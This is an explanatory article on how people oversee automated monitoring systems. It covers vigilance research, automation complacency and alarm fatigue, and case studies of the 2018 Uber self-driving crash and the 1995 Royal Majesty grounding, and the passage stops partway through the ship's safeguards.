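# Human oversight of automated monitoring systems and the handover from staff to automation

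## Background: what automated monitoring is and what people do around it

Automated monitoring is the use of a device or program to watch a process, place or person and to report or act on anything it classifies as abnormal. Examples include bedside monitors that sound an alarm when a patient's heartbeat turns irregular, alarm software in electricity control rooms, instruments that measure railway track from a moving train, and programs that search school video for guns or X-ray images for tumours. In most of these settings, staff once did the watching or still do part of it. A handover is the transfer of some or all of that work to a machine.

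After an organization hands monitoring over to an automated system, some people usually remain to oversee it. They need to know whether it is working, notice when it is wrong, and have the power to overrule it. Psychologists and engineers have studied how well people do this since the 1940s, first with radar crews and later in control rooms and cockpits.

### The links in a monitoring task

Monitoring has four steps: sensing the state of the world, interpreting it, deciding what to do, and acting. With a heart monitor, electrodes pick up a voltage, a program works out the rhythm and compares it with a limit, and staff judge whether the patient needs treatment and give it. An implanted defibrillator does all four steps without human involvement.

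*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes four stages that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For these degrees, the paper draws on an older ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank. At level one, the person does everything. At level five, the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves it. At level six, the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. At level ten, the computer acts and ignores the person.

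Critics object that a single scale can only describe cases where more automation means less human control, and Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he and his colleagues expected. The stages are more useful than the levels because two workplaces may both claim to keep a person in charge, even though in one the person looks at the patient and in the other only at the alarm. When a machine does both the sensing and the interpreting, any error it makes in either stage is passed on to the person, who may have no other information with which to catch it.

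### Why watching went to machines

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay while an observer watched a radar screen for the small blips that indicated German submarines. The observers were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why, according to the 2025 review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

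In Mackworth's Clock Test, a simplified monitoring job, volunteers watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face one step every second and reported each time it skipped a step. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 skips per half-hour, while Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives 12 in 20 minutes. On either count, no more than one movement in a hundred was a skip. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then declined more gradually for the rest of the two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter written with tank crews in mind. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It has since appeared in many other tasks, and at least half of the loss usually comes within the first 15 minutes.

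Mackworth also tried some remedies. A half-hour break restored performance completely. One group of volunteers waited for a telephone call, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and Shalev reports that their scores rose sharply. Klein and Feltmate (2025) count the call as an interruption in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of some 75 years of this research. They report that breaks, interruptions and feedback on results could shrink or remove the decrement, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

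When people monitor automation, the rarity of signals matters at least as much as the length of the shift. People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are infrequent, and those who first practise with frequent signals continue to detect more afterwards. A reliable machine rarely fails, so the person checking it works in about the worst conditions for noticing a failure.

Researchers still disagree about what declines during a long watch. Since the early 1960s they have used signal detection theory, which splits performance into two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart "signal" and "no signal" lie for the observer, in units of the spread in what the observer perceives. The criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a signal. Broadbent and Gregory found in 1963 that sensitivity held steady while the criterion grew stricter, so people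 became more reluctant to report signals. In the same year Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Klein and Feltmate think the case for a fall in sensitivity has weakened, and they stress the possibility that people stop attending to the display for stretches of the watch. The distinction matters in practice because someone who has grown too cautious may need a more accurate idea of how often signals occur, while someone who is daydreaming needs a break or another job.

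The vigilance decrement does not appear in every task. When Adams and his associates had people watch between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours, performance hardly declined, although the watchers missed signals throughout. The laboratory case for automating monitoring is therefore a little narrower than it sounds in summaries. It is strongest for long, dull watches with rare and faint signals, as in much safety work.

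### Bainbridge's ironies

By the early 1980s, automatic controllers ran much of the process industry, and designers tended to see the human operator as an unreliable part of the system that should be removed as far as possible. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this approach can enlarge the problem it is meant to remove.

She begins by observing that designers make errors too, and that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection that comes down to two duties: monitoring the automatic system, and taking over, or calling someone who can, when it goes wrong.

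Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a novice. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something is probably wrong with the process.

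An operator who takes over from automation also needs two kinds of knowledge. The first is an understanding of how the plant behaves, which comes from applying it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automation of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The second is a sense of what the process is doing right now. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. An operator summoned by an alarm has not had that time and must act on very little information.

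Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cited Mackworth to argue that people cannot watch a nearly uneventful display for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do it. Bainbridge then asked who notices when the alarm system fails, since operators will not watch it closely if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A monitor fails silently when it stops, or runs on wrong data, and nothing tells the people who rely on it. Bainbridge's question is still the right one to ask about any such failure.

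Bainbridge argued that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check it. The operator cannot follow its calculations in real time and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for these decisions in the first place, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when it differs from the computer's.

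The paper's claim that sustained vigilance is impossible is too strong, since performance in the clock test fell by only about a tenth in the first half-hour. Its points about skill rest on studies of process operators. Much of the rest is reasoning from experience, with a few anecdotes, such as one about a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. The paper gives no accident rates, and it notes that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish them. It is best read as a prediction of where handovers will fail, which accident reports and experiments can test.

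Bainbridge was not arguing against automation, and she wanted shutdown to be fully automatic where it is simple and cheap. For other cases she proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible, and even alarms on alarms. She also wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a good controller can hide a growing fault by correcting for it until the fault is too large to correct. The most successful systems, which need a person least often, may need the most spending on training. Nearly three decades later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, examined case studies from three fields that depend on complex technology to find where the ironies persisted.

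### Complacency, automation bias and alarm fatigue

People can err by trusting a machine too much or too little. The field's terms for these errors come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes paper mills where some operators rejected the automatic controllers and so lost part of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley added abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's role then becomes a by-product of the automation, much as Bainbridge had described.

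People often confuse three narrower terms. Automation complacency means checking a system less than its reliability warrants, so that its failures go unseen. Someone who seldom checks a device that almost never fails may be using their time sensibly. Automation bias means following a machine's recommendation, or failing to act because the machine gave none, despite available evidence to the contrary. Alarm fatigue means responding to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after exposure to many that needed no action.

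In a control room with a computer and an old pressure gauge, a complacent operator does not check the gauge because the computer has always been right. An operator with automation bias sees a high reading on the gauge but still accepts the computer's report that pressure is normal. An operator with alarm fatigue has heard so many alarms that night that he ignores the fortieth.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, linked automation bias with wrong advice from the machine and complacency with missing advice, and studied what people did at the automation's first failure after a run of correct performance. But a person who fails to act because no warning came may be showing either. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats the two as overlapping results of where people direct their attention.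 It reports that complacency appears in experts as well as beginners when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. It also reports that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

People tend to become complacent about a machine that is nearly always right, whereas they develop alarm fatigue when nearly all the alarms they hear are false. A single device can cause both problems.

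### Misses, false alarms and rare events

A monitor can fail to report a real event, which is a miss, or report an event that did not happen, which is a false alarm. Sellers tend to quote the share of real events detected and the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged. The person who answers the alarm needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are true. It depends on how rare the event is as well as on the detector.

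Suppose a system makes 100,000 checks a day and a real event occurs once in ten days, so that one check in a million concerns a real event. The detector catches 99% of events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless checks. That sounds excellent. Yet 0.1% of 100,000 is about 100 false alarms a day, while true alarms come to 0.099 a day, or roughly one every ten days. In symbols, with p for the rate of real events, H for the share detected and F for the false-alarm rate:

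positive predictive value = pH ÷ (pH + (1 − p)F) = 0.00000099 ÷ (0.00000099 + 0.001) ≈ 0.001

Only about one alarm in a thousand is true, so staff are unlikely to give the 900th alarm the same attention as the first. Silence is very trustworthy, because the detector misses an event only about once in 1,000 days. Staff learn to ignore the alarms and rely on the silence, and both habits are reasonable given these odds.

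Most detectors have a threshold, the reading at which the alarm sounds, and the obvious way to reduce false alarms is to raise it. The table shows the effect of doing so, using the textbook assumption that readings from harmless checks and from real events form two bell curves of equal width. Only the threshold changes, while the detector's ability to distinguish the two (d′) stays at about 5.4.

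| Harmless checks flagged | Real events detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | One missed event every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 1,000 a day | 1 in 10,000 | 27 years |
| 0.1% | 99% | 100 a day | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 years |
| 0.001% | 87.5% | 1 a day | 1 in 12 | 80 days |
| 0.0001% | 75% | 1 in ten days | 3 in 7 | 39 days |

The best row depends on how much harm a miss does and how much work a check takes. If each alarm takes a minute to examine, the 0.1% setting requires well under two hours of staff time a day, and the 1% setting nearly 17 hours. Designers usually favour few misses because they consider a false alarm the safer mistake. But staff who have stopped answering an alarm miss every real event it detects. Parasuraman and Riley point out that false alarms are a common cause of this disuse, and that they often arise because whoever set the threshold did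 not consider how rare the event was.

A second check can do better than a higher threshold. If another test, also with 99% detection but with a 1% false-alarm rate, examines only what the original detector flags, false alarms drop to one a day and the pair still catches 98% of events. Raising the threshold enough to get the same number of false alarms would catch only 87.5%. The gain holds only if the second test is independent, meaning that it does not share data, equipment or assumptions with the first. Otherwise both will tend to make the same mistakes. A person can be the second test if they look at something other than the machine's output.

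### Overriding the machine, and who is there to do it

An override is a person's power to cancel, correct or stop what an automated system reports or does, and also the effect of using that power. The lightest form is cancelling a single alarm, as when a nurse presses a silence button. This takes almost no effort, but the alarm may sound again within minutes if the cause remains. Correcting a decision is harder because the person needs independent evidence and enough standing to contradict the machine. Switching the system off is the most drastic form because somebody must then do its work, and Bainbridge's point that skills fade without use applies fully.

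People may have the authority to override or switch off an automated system but find it hard to use. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example from Poland in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers were allowed to change a category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. As an example of difficulty switching a system off, the EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots hesitated or struggled to override a system that pushed the aircraft's nose down, before two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

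The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The system must let the person intervene, and the person must have the information to judge its output, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish advisers had the formal means to intervene but lacked enough information and freedom. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some similar requirements legally binding.

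The results also depend on how an employer divides the work between staff and the machine. In the most cautious arrangement, a person checks everything and the machine provides an additional check. This preserves staff skills and gives people a chance to catch what the machine misses, but it saves little labour, and the human check easily becomes a formality. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the automated debt notices. But performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees approved them without reviewing them properly.

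Alternatively, a person checks only what the machine flags, which greatly reduces labour. Network security analysts work this way. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes how their software condenses traffic into alerts, which they investigate one by one, and most of which are false. The main danger with flagged cases is alarm fatigue. Nobody looks at the unflagged cases, so the machine's misses go unnoticed unless someone checks a sample of them.

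The arrangement that saves the most work calls a person only when the automation fails, as with the operator in Bainbridge's automated plant. It suits processes that can safely wait or shut themselves down, but something has to detect the failure and alert the person. The EDPS warns against assuming that an automated system will hand over control when a case is beyond its competence, because many systems cannot reliably detect when they have reached their limits, and even one that registers high uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing the case to a person.

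Anyone judging an automated monitor, such as one for heartbeats or railway lines, needs to answer three questions. How did people check that it worked? Could people override it, and did the override take effect? What was lost or gained when staff withdrew, compared with how well they had actually done the monitoring?

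## Complacency in the laboratory and in Uber's test car

People in aviation used the word "complacency" well before anyone had measured it. In the 1970s, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System had a complacency code for incidents. The coding manual defined it as self-satisfaction that may make people less vigilant because they assume without good reason that all is well. A coder can only infer this state of mind after something has gone wrong. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tried to produce it in a laboratory, where they could count what people missed.

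### The 1993 experiment

Forty people took part across two experiments. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe in detail the procedure for 24 adults, who first had ten minutes of practice. Each ran a simple flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. In the tracking task they used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window. In the fuel task they held two tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, while the flow rates varied and a pump sometimes stopped for a minute. In the monitoring task they watched four temperature and pressure gauges, whose pointers wobbled around the middle of the scale. A pointer that moved off centre counted as a malfunction.

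Participants did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand throughout, while a program monitored the gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the program detected one, a red light came on and the program corrected the gauge within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers told participants that the program was not completely reliable, that they had to catch whatever it missed, and that they should concentrate on the other two tasks.

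The researchers varied the program's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught. It always caught 14 of the 16 (87.5 percent) for some participants and always caught 9 (56.25 percent) for others. For the other half of the participants, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The psychologist Ellen Langer had proposed that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view as long as the device behaves the same way. The researchers therefore expected people to monitor a program of constant reliability less well than one whose reliability varied, whether the constant level was high or low.

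That is what happened. In the first ten minutes the groups did not differ reliably. After that, the people whose program varied in reliability did better, and the gap grew. After the fourth ten-minute block they caught more than 80 percent of the program's misses, while detection stayed low in the constant-reliability group. In the last 20 minutes of the two hours, the researchers switched the program off to simulate a total breakdown. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did worse than the others.

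Parasuraman and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Both groups had monitored the gauges about equally well by hand during practice, and the better group did not respond more slowly or neglect the tracking or the fuel to look at the gauges. The researchers were surprised that, among people whose program had constant reliability, the level of reliability made no detectable difference. People whose program missed seven malfunctions in ten minutes were about as poor at catching them as people whose program missed two. But with 24 participants spread over four arrangements, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest difference.

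In a control condition of the 1993 experiment, people only had to watch the gauges. They caught the program's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability changed. An earlier test with a simulated air-traffic control display had also not found the expected drop in detection. People spotted occasional failures of a computer aid about as well as they spotted the same situations unaided. So an automatic monitor does not by itself make people stop looking. In the 1993 experiment, detection got worse when the monitor behaved consistently and other work competed for attention.

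The experiment provides less evidence about control rooms and cockpits, where people work with a system for months and it may fail once a year. Participants here spent two hours with a program that missed at least 12 malfunctions an hour. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could also limit performance with automation that is 99 percent reliable or better, but the researchers did not test this. Monitoring is likely to be worse in real conditions, given the research on rare signals described in the previous section, although real operators have far more training and much more to lose.

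It is also debatable how much of the result was complacency in the strict sense of checking too little, because the researchers counted detections and did not record how often people looked at the gauges. Someone whose program caught 87.5 percent of malfunctions, and who had been told to concentrate on tracking and fuel, might reasonably have decided to spend little time on the gauges. In the changing condition the program caught 11.5 of 16 malfunctions on average. If people caught 80 percent of the rest, people and program together dealt with about 15 of 16, or 94 percent. That is better than the 87.5 percent the more reliable program would have caught alone, but the gain is much smaller than the difference in human detection suggests. This reasoning does not apply to people whose program caught only 56 percent, since seven malfunctions in every ten minutes depended entirely on them.

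### Does more automation make failures worse?

The 1993 experiment varied how reliable the automation was, while a related line of research varies how much of the job the automation does. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize the main hypothesis, which is named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance and reduce workload while everything works, but make performance worse when the automation fails. They give the example of a system that helps surgeons find their way inside the body. A surgeon using a more highly automated version should work faster and more accurately, but do worse when it fails.

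In 2014 members of this group pooled 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (more automation always goes with a lower score) to +1 (more automation always goes with a higher score).

| What the experiments measured | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
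|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these results. The workload figure combines conflicting results, with ratings falling with more automation in six experiments, staying the same in four and rising in two. The method considered only whether a difference was statistically significant, so a large effect and a small one could count the same.

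The sharpest finding came from six experiments that compared automation that only informs people with automation that also recommends or chooses an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers thought that people stay aware of the situation when they choose the action themselves. If this held up, designers could automate the information and leave the choice to a person. But the −0.90 is based on few experiments, and the researchers found the dividing line between informing and recommending by searching the data afterwards.

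Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who had spent about twenty years studying operators in realistic simulators, did not believe the result carried over to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had tested anyone but students. In those four, more automation improved routine performance once, worsened it once and made no difference twice. Three of the four measured situation awareness and found no effect on it. The only one that tested people after a breakdown, a study of air-traffic controllers, found no effect after the breakdown either. They also reported their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators, whose situation awareness improved as their procedures became more automated.

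They object partly to the idea of a single "degree" of automation. They cite a US Federal Aviation Administration report which found that several airlines had written policies around a fixed ladder of automation levels and then dropped them. Pilots choose the autopilot, autothrottle and other functions separately, and the combinations do not form a ladder.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the hypothesis with expert operators in a full-scale simulator and found no support for it. The operators tested a pressure relief system with the help of a computer system set to one of several degrees of automation. Wickens and colleagues replied with five criticisms. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. It had eight crews in each condition,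 perhaps too few to detect a difference. To measure situation awareness, Jamieson and Skraaning asked operators which plant readings were important, when they should have asked what the readings were. They also played down the operators' own reports that staying involved became harder as automation increased. Most seriously, the failure they simulated was in a plant valve, while the computer aid kept working.

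The last criticism seems to me to rule out the simulator study as a test of the hypothesis, because one would expect a working aid to help people deal with a broken valve. The critics answered each point in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), a rejoinder in the same journal, and kept their sceptical conclusion. Their complaint about the student samples still stands, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the evidence for complex workplaces is ambiguous. The trade-off is reasonably well established for novices doing laboratory tasks, but nobody has shown how large it is for trained crews.

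Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that "complacency" is a label presented as an explanation. An investigator blames a missed failure on the operator's complacency, but the evidence of complacency is the missed failure itself. Such an explanation cannot be proved wrong, and it gives nobody anything to fix. This criticism is fair for many accident reports. It is less fair to the experiments, in which researchers predicted who would miss more failures and under what conditions, and could have been wrong. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* also proposes a mechanism, using a computer simulation built from simple connected units. The simulation reproduces the basic loss of detection, the effects of changing reliability and of task complexity, and the recovery when people get the task back for a while. Researchers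 already knew these results when they built it, so it shows that one mechanism could produce all of them, but not that people's minds work that way.

Experience does not remove complacency either, which is another reason not to treat it as a personal failing. Parasuraman and Manzey report in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a colleague who looks at the same screen does not guarantee an independent check.

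### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own sensors and software, was driving itself, and an employee behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. This account follows the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, published in 2019.

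The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, but the software had difficulty identifying her. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then alternated between the two before classifying her as a bicycle. It had no provision for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

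With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognized that a collision was likely, but it did not brake because Uber had added a one-second pause before any emergency manoeuvre. The software reported hazards that were not there, and the company did not want the car to brake violently for them. The pause was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but nothing alerted the operator while it ran. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The system was designed to brake fully only if that could prevent a collision, and by then it could not. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

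At 44 miles per hour a car covers almost 20 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 30 metres before braking, and a hard stop takes roughly another 28. To stop in time, an attentive driver would therefore have had to start reacting about three seconds before the car reached Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. If the software had braked hard as soon as it recognized the danger, the impact speed would have been under 20 miles per hour. The alert came when the car was less than four metres away, too late for anyone to use the override.

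The operator was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had looked away from the road for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up again about one second before the impact. Until October 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to follow the software and record events. It then removed the second person and gave some of that work to the one who remained. The NTSB found that this increased the demands on the operator and removed a safeguard. Nobody else was in the car to notice that she had stopped watching the road. A camera faced her, but managers rarely reviewed its recordings.

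Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, a safeguard that did not depend on the operator, whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's lack of measures against automation complacency as a contributing factor. The conditions resembled those of the 1993 experiment in that the software drove acceptably most of the time and the operator had something else to look at. However, the laboratory participants were supposed to do their other tasks, while watching a television show on a phone is closer to boredom or misconduct. Research on partly automated cars has not settled how common such behaviour is. In their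 meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe the earlier studies as mixed. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the system engaged, and others did not.

Dekker and Hollnagel's objection applies here. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But calling her complacent explains very little of the sequence above. A company that expected operators to get bored could have kept the second operator, checked the video or left the Volvo's automatic braking on. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators, added real-time monitoring of the driver's attention, removed the one-second pause and kept the Volvo's automatic braking active.

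### Remedies with measured effects

If people stop looking because a machine is consistent and they have other work, one remedy is to give them the task back from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with the same kind of flight simulation, over three 30-minute sessions. For the first 40 minutes, everyone was poor at catching the program's misses. Some participants then watched the gauges by hand for ten minutes before the program took over again. From then on, they caught significantly more of its misses than people whose gauges had stayed automated throughout. In another group, only the people who had been doing badly got the task back, and they improved too.

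The other study in the 1992 report tested whether switching between manual and automated work is disruptive in itself. Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 young adults do all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated, and then by hand again, four times over. Performance on the remaining tasks generally improved while one was automated, though the benefit shrank with practice. Returning the task to manual control did no lasting harm to performance. Ten minutes is too short a time to lose a skill, so the study could not test for the fading skills that worried Bainbridge. It does suggest that where work is safe to do by hand, regular short spells of manual work would cause little disruption.

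The same study included a small test of how well people supervised the automation. The researchers made it err slightly now and then, for example by letting the target drift, and asked people afterwards what they had noticed. People reported 50 percent of these errors in the tracking task, 40 percent on the gauges and only 25 percent in the fuel task, which was the most complex. They did not have to respond to the errors at the time, so the figures are only a rough guide to their supervision.

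Varying the program's reliability also worked in the 1993 experiment, but in its worse periods the program caught 9 malfunctions instead of 14, and people had to make up the difference. Few organizations would deliberately make a real system less reliable. Most of the benefit probably comes from people seeing failures often enough to keep expecting them, and an organization can arrange that without making the real system worse if it plants failures it already knows about.

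The best-known example is threat image projection, airport security software that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags. A message then tells the screener whether they caught or missed the test image. The argument for doing this is that people often miss things that rarely appear. In a study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection after the targets became rare again.

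Planted cases also let managers measure how well staff respond to alarms. In the worked example in the previous section, staff received 100 false alarms a day and one true alarm about every ten days. If a manager plants five realistic test events a day, about one alarm in 21 needs a response, instead of one in a thousand. After a month the manager has 150 test results. If staff dealt properly with 135 of them, the manager can be fairly confident that their true rate is between 85 and 95 percent. Real events would have provided only about three cases in that month, too few to estimate the rate.

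The planted tests come from a library, so good scores show only that staff can find the kinds of threat somebody thought of. If the planted images look slightly artificial, staff may learn to spot the artifice. A test that appears as an ordinary alarm only checks whether people respond to alarms. Testing for complacency requires cases that the machine fails to flag, like the green "OK" light beside a pointer that has moved. Radiologists who read scans with AI help and people who approve AI agents' actions can both receive such cases, because somebody can withdraw a test record or request before it does harm.

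A company cannot plant a pedestrian on a public road to test an operator's attention. It can use a dummy on a closed track, and it can measure on every trip whether the operator is looking at the road. The unused recordings from Uber's camera matter because they could have provided that measurement.

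## The grounding of the Royal Majesty, 1995

In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on a voyage from Bermuda to Boston. Its officers had plotted their position every hour, but the ship was 17 nautical miles from where they believed it was. Checking instruments does little to catch an error if they all depend on the same wrong figure. Nobody was killed or injured, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

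### From Bermuda to the shoal

The ship left St. George's, Bermuda, at noon on 9 June with 1,509 people aboard. It took its position from GPS, which was accurate to about 100 metres. The backup was a Loran-C receiver next to the GPS receiver, which calculated position using signals from radio stations on land. At about 12:30 the navigator compared the two positions and found them within a mile of each other, which was normal so far from the American coast.

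At 12:52 the GPS receiver lost its satellite data because the antenna cable on the roof of the bridge was coming away from its connector. The data returned briefly at about 13:09 but had stopped permanently by 13:12. The cable lay unsecured where crew members sometimes walked, and someone had painted over it at least twice, but the NTSB could not establish why it had come loose.

Within seconds the receiver changed to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. It took the heading and speed from the ship's gyrocompass and speed log. Raytheon had designed the receiver in the 1980s, when the satellite network was incomplete and a fallback made sense. But dead reckoning cannot detect wind and current pushing a ship sideways. The autopilot treated the estimates as satellite positions and stopped correcting for drift, and an east-northeasterly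 wind and sea carried the ship off its track at about half a mile an hour. By 17:00 the next day, 10 June, it was 14 miles out of place, according to Degani's *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*.

At 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target about 7 miles away. He was expecting the BA buoy, which marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, at about that time and bearing, and the target appeared exactly on the buoy's symbol on his radar map. The target was probably the AR buoy, which marked a wreck 15 miles west-southwest of the BA buoy. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye as the ship passed. He told the captain that they had passed the BA buoy, but did not mention that he had seen it only on radar.

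The second officer took over at 20:00. Half an hour later a lookout reported a yellow light, and then both lookouts reported high red lights, which were on Nantucket and not normally visible from the traffic lanes. He acknowledged the reports and did nothing. At 20:42 a fishing vessel radioed a cruise ship, giving a position about 17 miles from where he thought his ship was. The NTSB considered it reasonable that he did not respond, since the call did not sound urgent. He never saw the next buoy, BB, but told the master that he had. He later testified that the GPS showed the ship on track and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy.

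Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. At about 22:20 the ship veered sharply, and the second officer switched from autopilot to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered hard right rudder, but the ship grounded at 22:25 before the helmsman could respond. Manual steering had been available for the whole voyage and worked when the second officer used it, but for 33 hours nobody had known there was a reason to switch.

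### What each safeguard did

The GPS receiver gave four signals when it lost the satellites. It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm. It displayed SOL, meaning it had no satellite solution, and DR, for dead reckoning. It changed a marker in its output data from "valid" to "invalid". It also closed a switch that an installer could have connected to an external alarm.

Tests after the accident showed that all four warnings worked, but none alerted an officer. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, where the chirp was hard to hear, and nobody had connected an alarm to the switch. The letters stayed on the screen for the rest of the voyage. All three watch officers said they knew what the letters meant, but none noticed them while reading positions from the same screen.

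The autopilot ignored the marker because its designers and the receiver's designers had made different assumptions. The industry's data standard had no mode code for a GPS receiver that had switched to dead reckoning, so Raytheon's device continued to identify itself as GPS and used the marker to warn that its data were invalid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat an unchanging position. The autopilot's software could handle any of these but did not read the marker.

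The autopilot also continuously made its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. This was an independent check while the GPS receiver had satellite data. After the cable failed, the receiver and the autopilot were both dead reckoning from the same gyrocompass and speed log, so their positions matched. At half a mile an hour, the ship drifted 200 metres in about 13 minutes, but the alarm stayed silent until the grounding. A separate alarm for leaving the planned track also stayed silent because it measured the distance from the track to the GPS position.

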